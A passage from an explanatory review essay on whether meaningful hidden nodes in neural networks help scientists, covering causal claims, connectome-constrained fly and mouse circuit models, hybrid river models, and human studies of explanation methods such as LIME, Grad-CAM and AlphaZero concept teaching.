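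For both kinds of model, an untrained network is an important comparison. It would probably yield features for single letters and short patterns, since these are visible in the input. It is less likely to yield a feature for a binding site whose parts are far apart in the sequence, so finding one in a trained network would be better evidence of learning.

### A network model and the mouse's visual system

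In neuroscience, researchers can compare a network's internal activity with measurements from inside the system it models. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, did this for a large network that predicts how neurons in the mouse's visual cortex respond to videos. The network's encoder picks out visual patterns, a recurrent stage combines them over time, and a readout stage, trained separately for each mouse, turns the result into predicted responses. They gave the network moving stripes and other moving patterns as input, and compared each stage's activity with recordings of how the retina and the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to similar patterns.

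The table gives the average of four measures of similarity between the network's activity and the recordings:

| Stage of the network | Retina | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, range over six layers | 0.26–0.33 | 0.21–0.32 |
| Recurrent stage | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Readout stage | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Output | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The network's recurrent stage was the most similar to both the retina and V1. If the network's stages corresponded to those of the mouse, the encoder would have been the most similar to the retina. Some groups of encoder nodes responded strongly to every pattern, which no neurons in the retina do. The readout nodes fell into separate clusters of nearly identical responses, while responses in V1 change smoothly from neuron to neuron. The output resembled V1 more than the readout did, although many of its responses were briefer than those of real neurons. Bertram and colleagues call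 the network a "partial digital twin".

These measures can also mislead. One of the four gave the encoder's first layer a high score for similarity to the biological data, but Bertram and colleagues attribute this to the repeating stripes, which made the layer's activity loop. They therefore also examined individual nodes' responses and how activity developed over time.

This comparison has firmer support from outside the model than those with rivers or molecules, because the names "retina" and "V1" refer to recordings of real neurons. But it covers only one network and a limited set of patterns, and similar activity does not show that the network and the mouse compute in the same way. The comparison mostly revealed things about the network, in particular that a network can predict neurons' activity accurately with a readout stage unlike anything in the retina or cortex. Bertram and colleagues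 suggest building recurrence into the earlier stages, where the retina also has some.

### What a causal claim about hidden nodes requires

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about hidden nodes on a scale devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An association means that two things occur together, as when a probe reads soil moisture from an LSTM. An intervention shows that changing one thing changes another, as when an ablation alters the predicted flow. A counterfactual concerns a single case, such as whether last Tuesday's prediction would have changed if the network's memory of soil moisture had been lower. Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't establish a stronger kind.

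In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported. For example, a paper might say that a network "encodes" a concept when the researchers had only trained a probe. The result depends on how strongly readers interpret such verbs. Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

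Interventions also have limits. If replacing some hidden values changes the output, those values can influence it, but others might have the same effect. Likewise, if strengthening a feature changes the output, as it did in the protein model, the feature can be used to control the output. But it may combine several concepts, or strengthening it may push the network into a state that never occurs naturally.

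The problem is worse for sparse autoencoders, because many different sets of features can reconstruct the hidden activity about equally well. If $c$ is the list of real quantities behind the data, a scientist would like the features to satisfy

$$f = PDc,$$

where $D$ rescales the quantities and $P$ changes their order. For the imaginary cell, the features $(2b, a)$ would be acceptable because each one follows a single process, but $(a + b, a - b)$ would not. A good reconstruction with few active features doesn't guarantee this. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers need suitable data as well, in particular examples in which one quantity changes without the other. A biologist might provide them by measuring pairs of cells that differ only in whether a drug has blocked process $a$.

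*Position* (2026) argues that researchers who make causal claims about a network's insides should list the assumptions behind those claims, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. Its objection, summarized as "Validation is not identification," is that papers often report a good score for an explanation instead of stating these assumptions.

### The pragmatic defence

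Neel Nanda and colleagues, who work on interpreting language models, argued in 2025 that researchers should judge interpretability methods by whether they help with well-chosen practical tasks. On this view, a probe that gives good answers is useful even if no one can prove that it found the only correct description of the network. Researchers have had practical successes in using directions in hidden activity to make language models refuse requests, and in teaching chess grandmasters concepts extracted from a chess network.

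Joshi and colleagues accept that this may be enough for exploration, but reply that success on one set of examples often doesn't carry over to others. They cite probes that failed when the data changed and edits to language models that stopped working when someone rephrased the question. If researchers know which assumption a method relies on, they can predict when it will fail.

How much this matters depends on what the scientist wants from the network. A hydrologist who needs estimates of soil moisture where there are no sensors can test a probe against sensors in catchments not used to train it. If it does well there, she can use it without knowing whether the LSTM needs soil moisture to predict river flow. But if she says the LSTM predicts floods because it keeps track of soil moisture, she has to change that part of its memory and show that the predicted floods change too.

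## Do meaningful nodes predict measurements and interventions better?

Changing a network's memory of soil moisture shows what the network relies on. To find out whether a hidden node stands for something real, a scientist also has to compare it with the real system. She can check whether the node's value matches measurements of the real quantity that were kept out of training. She can also change the real quantity, change the node in the same way, and check whether the predicted outcome changes as the real one does.

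We can't run these tests on an input-output explanation, because it has no node to compare or change. Lacking nodes doesn't by itself make it worse at predicting the result of an experiment, so meaningful nodes should be compared with an input-output explanation that could plausibly predict better.

### What would a fair rival look like?

Suppose that gene 1 feeds both processes of the imaginary cell, so that $a = x_1 + x_2$ and $b = x_1 + x_3 + x_4$, and that a new drug halves process $a$. With gene activities of 1, 2, 1 and 1, growth is $3 \times 3 = 9$ without the drug and $1.5 \times 3 = 4.5$ with it. A scientist whose network has an accurate node for process $a$ can halve that node and get 4.5. If she can change only the inputs, she might imitate the drug by halving genes 1 and 2. That also weakens process $b$, so she gets $1.5 \times 2.5 = 3.75$.

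She could also give an ordinary network the drug's dose as an extra input. After training on enough treated cells, it would predict 4.5 without a node for process $a$. A network with meaningful nodes can therefore predict better than this one only when there is little or no data on the intervention.

Another model to compare against is a network of the same size, trained on the same data without the constraints that are supposed to give the nodes their meaning. If it predicts the drug's effect equally well, the constraints weren't needed for that prediction.

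### Two circuits that differ only under intervention

Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this second kind in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*. Optogenetics gives chosen neurons light-sensitive channels, so experimenters can switch them on with light. To silence a brain area, experimenters usually switch on its inhibitory neurons, which quiet their neighbours.

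Sourmpis and colleagues first show why recordings alone may not be enough. Two areas, A and B, are either both active or both quiet. In a feedforward circuit, an outside signal activates A with probability $p_0$, and A then activates B. In a recurrent circuit, each area receives its own signal with probability $p_1$, and either area activates the other. Both areas are then active with probability $2p_1 - p_1^2$, which equals $p_0$ if

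$$p_1 = 1 - \sqrt{1 - p_0}.$$

If $p_0$ is 0.5, $p_1$ is about 0.29. Both circuits are active in half of all trials, and we can't tell them apart from any number of recordings of the two areas' on-off activity. But silencing B leaves A active in 50% of trials in the feedforward circuit and only 29% in the recurrent one.

They then built a detailed version of each circuit, with 500 simulated neurons and nearly identical activity without light. They recorded 2,000 trials from each, trained networks on half of them, and kept the other half for testing. None of the training trials included light.

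Each network had 500 nodes, one for every neuron in the circuit. The generic network allowed any connection between them. The constrained network followed four biological rules:

- Each neuron either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits all of them (Dale's law).
- Inhibitory neurons connect only to neurons in their own area.
- A penalty keeps connections between areas sparse.
- Neurons send brief spikes rather than continuously varying signals.

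The nodes of both networks were named after neurons, and training matched each node's average activity to that of its neuron. The experiment therefore compares two ways of supporting those names and doesn't test named nodes against an input-output model.

### Accuracy before and after the light

The table gives the distance between each network's activity and that of the real circuit in area A, with and without light on area B. Lower is better. The last four rows show the constrained network with one rule removed.

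| Network | Feedforward, no light | Feedforward, light | Recurrent, no light | Recurrent, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Constrained | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| Without local inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| Without the sparsity penalty | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

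The generic network fitted the ordinary trials slightly better and the light trials much worse. A scientist who chose between the two by their accuracy on ordinary trials would have chosen the wrong one. Sourmpis and colleagues also tested how well the networks reproduced the light's effect on the share of trials in which area A became active. The constrained networks were off by 7 percentage points on average, and the generic ones by 48.5.

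Dale's law and local inhibition mattered most. If a network wrongly contains inhibitory connections from B to A, switching on B's inhibitory neurons directly suppresses A, which can't happen in the real circuit. This mistake is hard to detect in ordinary trials because other connections can compensate for it. The evidence on the other two rules is mixed. Removing the sparsity penalty seemed very harmful in the feedforward circuit, but the distance was 1.37 with a confidence interval of ±1.42.

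This simulation favoured the constrained network, because the circuits it had to reconstruct followed the same rules about signs and inhibition. The 7-point error is also less impressive for silencing, because silencing B changed the share of active trials by 0 points in the feedforward circuit and 3 in the recurrent one, so predicting no effect would have been almost exactly right. The generic network predicted that every trial would become active.

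### The same test in mice

Sourmpis and colleagues repeated the test with recordings from 18 mice. The mice had learned to lick a spout if they felt a whisker touch, but only after a one-second delay and a tone. The networks had 1,500 nodes, each matched to a recorded neuron in one of six brain areas, and also predicted jaw movement. The generic network again fitted the ordinary trials better, with a distance of 0.62 against 0.76.

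The experimenters had silenced one area at a time during the touch, the delay or the response, and recorded how often the mice still licked. The constrained networks predicted the change in licking with an average error of 16 percentage points, compared with 21 for the generic networks. The difference was statistically significant, but it is based on three to six trained networks of each kind. The constrained networks also underestimated the effect of silencing three of the six areas.

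Nobody knows what current strength in the model corresponds to the light in the experiment, so Sourmpis and colleagues chose the strength at which their own constrained network best reproduced the mice's licking. This weakens the result, because although they did not train any connections on the light trials, they did use those trials to set the current strength in that network's favor. A fairer test would choose the best strength separately for each network, or choose it using some brain areas and test the networks on the others.

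Predicting responses to new stimuli is an easier test for a model than predicting the effect of silencing a particular type of neuron. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* describes a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex. Researchers trained it on responses to moving stripes, and it then also predicted responses to other stimuli. An ordinary network may do well on that test even if its stages don't resemble the brain's. But to predict the effect of silencing a type of neuron, a model needs something that corresponds to that type.

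### A fly's visual system, wired from a map

A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons, which biologists make from electron microscope images. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used one to build a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. For each connection, they set

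$$\text{weight} = \text{sign} \times \text{strength per synapse} \times \text{number of synapses}.$$

The number of synapses came from the connectome, and the sign of each connection came from data on the chemicals that the neurons release and detect. Training could change only two properties of each type of neuron and the strength per synapse, which was the same for all connections between the same two types of neuron. This left 734 adjustable numbers, compared with more than a million for a network without the connectome.

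The team trained 50 copies of the network to estimate motion in clips from an animated film, with a small second network turning its activity into an estimate. They used no recordings of neurons in training, so comparing the nodes with measurements from 26 published studies tested whether the nodes match measurements that the network was not trained on.

Some neurons in the fly's eye respond more strongly when light increases, others when it decreases. Biologists had established which change 32 of the neuron types respond to more strongly. The typical prediction across the copies was right for all 32, and the single copy that estimated motion best was right for 30. The copies also correctly predicted that two groups of neurons, T4 and T5, respond to the direction of motion, while the neurons that feed into them don't.

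The builders already knew these results, so their design choices could have favoured them, even though the model wasn't trained on the recordings. A stronger test would be a prediction that biologists haven't yet checked, such as the model's prediction that a cell type called TmY3 also detects motion, through a separate pathway.

### Which parts of the map mattered

Lappalainen and colleagues removed information from the network to see which predictions got worse. With the full wiring map but random values for everything else, the network still predicted the preference for light or dark well. It predicted the response to direction badly, so that prediction needed training as well as the wiring map.

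A trained network given the signs but not the numbers of synapses could still predict which neurons respond to direction, but not which direction they prefer. Its predictions were poor when it was given only a list of which types connect to which, and also when the team treated all excitatory types as one type and all inhibitory types as another. The nodes in these reduced networks still stood for the same neurons, so names alone were not enough here either.

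A simulation suggests that sparse wiring makes such predictions easier. The team generated artificial networks and trained copies to do the same task, using only information about which nodes were connected. The median correlation between the activity of the copied nodes and the originals was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. With fairly good information about the strength of each connection, the correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the network was.

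### Copies that disagree

Even with the full map, the 50 copies fell into three groups according to how a neuron called T4c responded. T4c correctly preferred upward motion in the first group, preferred downward motion in the second, and had no preference in the third. The groups' average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively, so task error barely distinguished the correct preference from the opposite one.

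Measuring a single type of neuron can resolve much of this. The copies in which T4c preferred upward motion also had the correct preferences for Mi4 and Mi9, two of the types that feed into it. In a 2025 study, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar made the general point that wiring alone often doesn't determine activity, but recordings from a few well-chosen neurons can.

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks and found that harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their weights less alike. If this holds for models of real circuits, training on a demanding task may give stronger support to claims about what a node does than to claims about how strongly it is connected.

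*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested the published fly models further. It compared the preferred directions of T4 and T5 neurons in all 50 copies with the known ones, and 190 of 400 were within 45 degrees, compared with about 100 expected from guessing. In the ten copies ranked best, 51 of 80 were that close. Dhawan also reports that *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* (Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii, 2026) retrained such models and found that good performance on the task did not reliably identify the copies with realistic neurons. A biologist who relies on one copy could therefore easily get a wrong answer about a particular neuron.

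Dhawan also trained ordinary image networks on the same task. Those with as many adjustable values as the fly model and its decoder had a slightly lower average error, 1,099 against 1,133. Predicting no motion at all gives 1,210. The fly models did slightly worse even though they may have seen some of the test clips during training. So the map didn't make the network better at its task, but it did give biologists a T4 node they could compare with a T4 neuron.

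The models did worse when Dhawan compared their behaviour with that of flies. A certain stationary pattern of brightness gives flies an illusion of motion. They turn when they see it, but much less if experimenters silence T4 and T5. For each of the pattern's two versions, only 3 of the 50 copies detected motion in the same direction as flies, and none did for both, so there was no illusion for silencing to remove. For real motion, silencing the T4 and T5 nodes left motion detection intact in at most two of eight test clips in 40 copies, but in six clips in two other copies. Even the large effects are hard to interpret, because silencing these nodes also removed 8 of the 34 cell types that the decoder reads.

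### Giving shuffled wiring a fair chance

Researchers also use random-wiring controls for connectomes. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) built a network of 172,433 neurons from a fly's connectome and used it to steer a simulated body towards smells, without training and with all other values taken from an earlier model. The body reached 95% of the smell sources with this network, compared with 18% with a rewired version in which every neuron kept its number of connections and their signs.

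Such comparisons can favour the real wiring, as Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, explains. A connectome doesn't specify how excitable neurons are or how quickly they learn, so modellers often adjust these settings until the network with the real wiring works. They then use the same settings for the shuffled one. Suppose that the two wirings are equally good on average and that the modeller keeps only the settings at which the real one scores well. The real wiring will then appear better by

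$$\sigma(1-\rho)\,\lambda,$$

where $\sigma$ is how much the scores vary between settings, $\rho$ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and $\lambda$ is how many standard deviations above average the kept scores are. (The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve.) With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, keeping the best half of the settings creates a false advantage of 0.04. Keeping the best tenth creates one of 0.09.

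Liu compared three ways of choosing the settings in a model of the mushroom body, the part of the fly's brain that learns smells. The table shows how much better the model's memory for smells was with the real wiring than with shuffled wiring, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Wiring that Liu shuffled | Settings chosen for the real wiring | Best settings for each wiring | Best settings for each, within measured limits |
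|---|---|---|---|
| Separate routes for reward and punishment signals | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Outputs of the Kenyon cells, which represent smells | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

The separate routes help however one chooses the settings, but the advantage of the Kenyon cells' real outputs reverses when the settings have to agree with measurements from flies. This reversal points to a fault in the model, not in the fly's wiring. One subtype makes up about 18% of all Kenyon cells, but imaging suggests that it makes up about 44% of the active ones, and when the model is set to match that share, the version with the real wiring doesn't learn at all.

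Liu also mirrored the wiring of Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model. A mirrored visual system should detect motion about as well as the original, and Liu constructed settings with which it nearly does. But with the settings trained for the original, the mirrored version did worse than a spatially shuffled one in all 50 copies of the model. This ranking reflects the inherited settings rather than the quality of the wiring.

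The choice of light strength in the mouse experiment carries the same kind of risk. The 5-point gap could shrink if each network had its own setting, but the choice may not explain the whole gap, since the constrained network also did better in the simulation. The difference between 95% and 18% in the smell-seeking network is harder to dismiss, although the rewired version of that network also inherited its settings.

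### When a flexible part hides a wrong one

A neural network that fills in one term of a trusted equation can also make up for errors in the rest of it. For example, a hydrologist might model a catchment as a single store of water that loses a fraction $k_t$ of its contents $S_t$ to the river each day, with a network choosing the fraction from the weather:

$$Q_t = k_t S_t.$$

If the real catchment holds 100 mm and releases 5 mm, the right fraction is 0.05. If the model holds 50 mm, the network can output 0.1 and still predict a flow of 5 mm. After 10 mm of rain, the real store holds 105 mm and the model's holds 55 mm. The model's store stays 50 mm too low, but it rises and falls exactly with the real one, so its correlation with measurements would be 1. Pumping out 60 mm would reveal the error, because the model's store would run dry while the real catchment still held water.

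Eduardo Acuña Espinoza and colleagues tested this kind of compensation on British rivers in their 2024 paper *To Bucket or not to Bucket?* They used an LSTM to set the parameters of a traditional model made of water stores. The hybrid predicted flow about as well as an LSTM alone and better than the traditional model. When they deliberately made the structure of the stores less realistic, the LSTM largely compensated, so they concluded that hydrologists should not choose between such hybrids on flow predictions alone. With a well-tested structure, though, the hybrid could recover quantities it had not been trained on, which was its remaining advantage over the LSTM alone.

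Biologists use a similar approach to find unknown terms in an equation. Crossley, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable mechanistic operator recovery with biologically-informed neural networks*, study populations whose density $u$ changes over time $t$ and position $x$ according to

$$\partial_t u = u\,G(u) - \partial_x J, \qquad J = u\,V(u) - D(u)\,\partial_x u.$$

Here $\partial_t$ and $\partial_x$ are rates of change over time and position, and $J$ is the net flow of organisms past a point. $D$ describes random spreading, $V$ directed movement, and $G$ growth. One network learns the density from noisy measurements, and up to three others learn the unknown terms. Training penalises errors in the density and any mismatch between the two sides of the equation. Crossley and colleagues generated artificial data from five equations, so they knew the correct terms.

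They found that moderately flexible networks recovered the terms better than very flexible ones, and that the two penalties had to be balanced. Giving the equation too little weight can produce an excellent fit to the data but the wrong terms. Small changes in the design or training may also greatly alter the terms while barely changing the predicted density.

Their simplest test case can show how far this can go. The population starts as one smooth wave around a density of 0.5, and it only spreads, with $D = 0.5$. For this particular wave, the effect of spreading is

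$$\frac{1}{2}\,\partial_x^2 u = -\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\pi}{7}\right)^2\left(u - \frac{1}{2}\right) \approx -0.1\,(u - 0.5).$$

A population that never moves, but grows where its density is below 0.5 and shrinks where it is above, with $u\,G(u) = -0.1(u - 0.5)$, would produce exactly the same data. Crossley and colleagues avoid this confusion by building into the networks which kinds of term are present. A biologist who didn't know which were present could start a second population with waves half as long. These waves would fade four times as fast if the organisms spread, but at the same rate as before if the population grows and shrinks in place.

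### When did meaning pay off?

Meaningful nodes helped most when biologists had measured a constraint and the intervention depended on it. The light used to silence an area activates inhibitory neurons, and the rules that improved the predictions limit what those neurons can do and where. In the fly model, the signs of the connections affected the preference between light and dark, while the numbers of synapses affected the preferred direction. The rules about spikes and sparsity had less consistent effects, perhaps because silencing a whole area doesn't depend much on precise timing.

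A one-to-one match between nodes and neurons makes these tests possible, but doesn't ensure that a network passes them. The generic networks had such a match and fit ordinary trials better, but still failed. Most visible networks in genomics constrain the meaning of their nodes even less, since they record which genes belong to a pathway but not whether a gene activates or blocks it. This may be one reason why random wiring usually predicts as well as pathway wiring there. Meaningful parts also did little to improve predictions when a flexible part of the model could compensate for a wrong one, as in the hybrid river models.

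None of these experiments included a network that takes the intervention as an extra input, and for the mice it might have won. Six areas and three time windows allow at most 18 ways to silence one area, so a laboratory can simply try them all and train a network on the results. Named neurons would be more useful when there are too many possible interventions to try, for instance when an experimenter wants to stimulate 20 neurons out of 1,500. Sourmpis and colleagues suggest choosing them by their estimated effect on the jaw's movement $Y$,

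$$\Delta Y \approx \sum_{i} \frac{dY}{du_i}\,\Delta u_i,$$

where $\Delta u_i$ is the small current that the light adds to neuron $i$, and the constrained network supplies the slopes. Stimulating the neurons with the highest slopes increased the movement, and stimulating those with the lowest reduced it. So far, however, they have tried this only on a simulated mouse, whose brain was another constrained network.

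## How could one test which kind of explanation gives people better understanding?

A network can correctly predict the result of an experiment even if the scientist using it has learned nothing about the cell or the brain. So researchers have to test readers to find out which kind of explanation gives them better understanding. They can give some readers an account of the hidden nodes and others an input-output explanation, then compare what the two groups can do.

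### Measures that can mislead

The network's accuracy is no use for this comparison, because it stays the same whichever explanation the scientist reads.

How convincing an explanation feels is not a reliable measure of understanding either. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, quotes Carl Craver's warning that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding." She adds that people's expectations affect which explanations satisfy them, so they may overlook a more accurate one. This is a particular risk with named nodes, because a familiar pathway name can make an explanation feel right even if the node doesn't track the pathway's activity.

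*Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) shows why agreement with textbooks is a weak test of an explanation, even though it looks more objective. In one example, a network examines pictures of tissue for tumours whose cells can't repair certain copying errors in DNA. A heatmap showed that the network relied on mucus-rich regions, which biologists already associated with this defect. But researchers needed the known mechanism to make sense of the heatmap, so the match could not count as a test of that mechanism. An explanation could also score badly because it revealed something missing from the textbooks.

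Boge and Mosig compare untested explanations to "just so stories", a term for accounts in evolutionary biology that find a use for every trait and that no observation could refute. They argue that explaining a network can help scientists understand the phenomenon, but only if the explanation leads to a hypothesis that could turn out to be false.

The history of scurvy illustrates what an explanation can add to a rule that works. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured the disease, and from 1797 the British navy gave its sailors a daily ration. Yet the remedy kept failing for more than a century, because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. These failures made sense only after chemists had identified vitamin C. "Lemons prevent scurvy" relates an input to an output, and vitamin C is an intermediate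 quantity that explains when the rule fails. The navy could have found the failures without knowing about vitamin C, but it would have had to test each new kind of juice separately.

### What a reader should be able to do

Four tasks come closer to measuring understanding. For the imaginary cell whose growth is the product of processes $a$ and $b$, they could look like this:

- **Predicting unseen cases.** The reader sees the gene activities of a new cell and says whether it will grow faster than another.
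- **Predicting interventions.** She says what will happen to growth if someone silences gene 1, or if a drug halves process $a$.
- **Finding a planted error.** The researchers put a mistake into the data or the explanation and see whether she notices it. Yuri Lazebnik proposed a similar standard in 2002, when he asked whether biologists' methods would allow them to fix a broken radio.
- **Choosing the next experiment.** She picks the experiment that would best distinguish between two hypotheses.

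Researchers can score the last task with a formula that Boge and Mosig take from the philosophers Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger. It measures how well a hypothesis $H$ explains a result $E$:

$$\text{explanatory power} = \frac{P(H \mid E) - P(H \mid \text{not } E)}{P(H \mid E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)}.$$

The value runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the result has no bearing on the hypothesis. Suppose a drug slows growth and is equally likely to block process $a$ or process $b$. The reader could measure process $a$, which falls with a probability of 0.9 if the drug blocks $a$ and 0.1 if it blocks $b$. If $E$ is a fall in process $a$, the hypothesis that the drug blocks $a$ has a power of $(0.9 - 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8$, and the hypothesis that it blocks $b$ has a power of −0.8. Measuring process $a$ is therefore a better choice than measuring growth again, where both hypotheses predict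 the same fall and so have a power of 0.

Boge and Mosig's best example of an explanation that passed a test is an input-output explanation. In 2021, Feldmann and colleagues trained models to distinguish compounds that act on one protein from compounds that act on two. For some pairs of proteins, the team used Shapley values to identify caffeine as a part that many of the two-protein compounds shared. They then found an earlier study of different compounds that had confirmed that caffeine derivatives act on both proteins of one such pair. Boge and Mosig conclude that a connection with caffeine was the only reasonable explanation left. This goes a little too far, because nobody had compared a varied set of compounds containing caffeine with a similar set without it, a test Boge and Mosig themselves recommend. The models were random forests, which have no hidden nodes, so the example can't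 show whether hidden nodes would have led to the same idea.

### Can people predict what a model will do?

Some experiments have tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran such tests with 32 students who had taken a computer science or statistics course. They used two neural networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

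In one type of test, the students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. Next they saw the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the other type, they saw a case with the network's output and predicted its output for an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. Hase and Bansal chose the cases so that the network was wrong as often as it was right, so a student couldn't do well just by knowing the true answer.

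They tried five methods and grouped the results by dataset and by type of test, which gave 20 comparisons. Two showed a clear improvement:

- LIME, which approximates the network near one case by a simple weighted sum of the inputs, raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval ±8.8).
- A method called Prototype raised accuracy on altered cases by 9.5 points (±8.6).

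Even if no method worked, 20 comparisons at the 5% level would produce about one statistically significant result on average, so this is weak evidence. The students also answered without explanations first every time, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

Of the five methods, Prototype comes closest to explaining a network by its internal workings. It compares a case's hidden values with those of stored examples and shows the student the most similar example. But it doesn't assign a meaning to any hidden node, and it is a separate network from the one the other methods explained. Its result therefore doesn't show that looking at hidden nodes helps.

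The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings did not reliably predict which explanations helped. An explanation that combined four methods got some of the highest ratings, but it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points on the income data and 3.8 on the reviews, and neither gain was statistically significant.

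Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger experiment with 1,150 people recruited online. They put each person in only one group, so practice could not favour the explanations. Participants studied images with a network's predictions and then predicted its output for new images without seeing explanations. There were three tasks:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The network had a planted flaw: it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
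- **Leaves.** The network distinguished two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart.
- **Foxes.** The network often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

One group got no explanations. Another got an uninformative control, a map of the eye-catching parts of each image that had nothing to do with the network. Each of the other six groups got maps from one attribution method. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last of three rounds for some of these groups, with about 30 people in each:

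| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Uninformative map | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Over all three rounds, three methods, including Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. Three, including SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, helped with the leaves. None helped with the foxes. Grad-CAM, which did best at exposing the planted flaw, computes its maps using a hidden layer but shows people only which parts of the image mattered.

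Colin and colleagues also checked a popular automatic measure, which removes the pixels an explanation scores highest and records how far the network's output falls. Methods that did well on this measure helped people no more than other methods did, and may have helped them slightly less. Measuring how closely an explanation follows the network therefore can't replace testing whether it helps people understand.

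Colin and colleagues suggest that attributions failed for the foxes because a map shows which parts of an image the network uses, but not which features of those parts matter. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, people still don't know whether the network relies on their shape, their size or something else. In their data, attributions helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

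A meaningful hidden node could supply this missing information, for example by standing for "large ears". But Colin and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people had to find planted biases in a network trained on artificial images. Some got explanations in terms of concepts, which researchers usually derive from hidden activity. Others got counterfactual explanations, which show how changing an image changes the output. People found the biases no better with either kind than with no explanation. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly comparing the two approaches.

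All these participants had to understand a model rather than the phenomenon it models. Someone who discovers that a network identifies wolves by the snow in an image can predict its output very well but has learned nothing about wolves.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used hidden activity to teach people something new. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. The team looked for chess ideas in it that even the best players didn't know, in three steps:

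1. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with weaker alternatives. They then searched for a direction in its hidden activity that separated the preferred line from the others, using as few nodes as possible. Each such direction counted as a concept.
2. They tested whether the concept was teachable. They trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for the concept, and checked whether it then chose the final version's moves more often in other examples. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned more slowly.
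3. They kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from the hidden activity for AlphaZero's games than from the hidden activity for human games.

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, trying about four puzzles per concept. In the lesson, they were shown AlphaZero's own lines of play for those puzzles, and they then tried about four new ones per concept. As a group, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, and the one who improved most went from 0 to 5 out of 12. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

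Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because if eight gains, three ties and two losses add up to 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. The gain may still be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

The study also lacked a group of grandmasters who learned from random AlphaZero positions, although the team did make that comparison when teaching a network. The players may have just learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that players of this strength already look for such moves routinely.

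Hidden activity determined only which positions the grandmasters studied; they never saw a hidden node, a concept's name or an attribution. The experiment therefore suggests that hidden nodes can also help choose instructive examples. A biologist might similarly learn from a set of cells that a network represents in the same way, even if nobody can name what the cells have in common.

None of the experiments with students, online volunteers or grandmasters compared hidden-node with input-output explanations for scientists who wanted to learn about a phenomenon.

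### A chip that engineers already understand

Researchers can also test methods of explanation on a system whose workings they know. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They simulated its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) while the chip started up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

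First they disabled the transistors one at a time. This had no effect for 1,565 of them, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped only one or two games for the other 385. A transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong helps with some simple operation, such as addition, that happened to matter for only that game. Calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would therefore be wrong, even though the experiment would seem to support the name.

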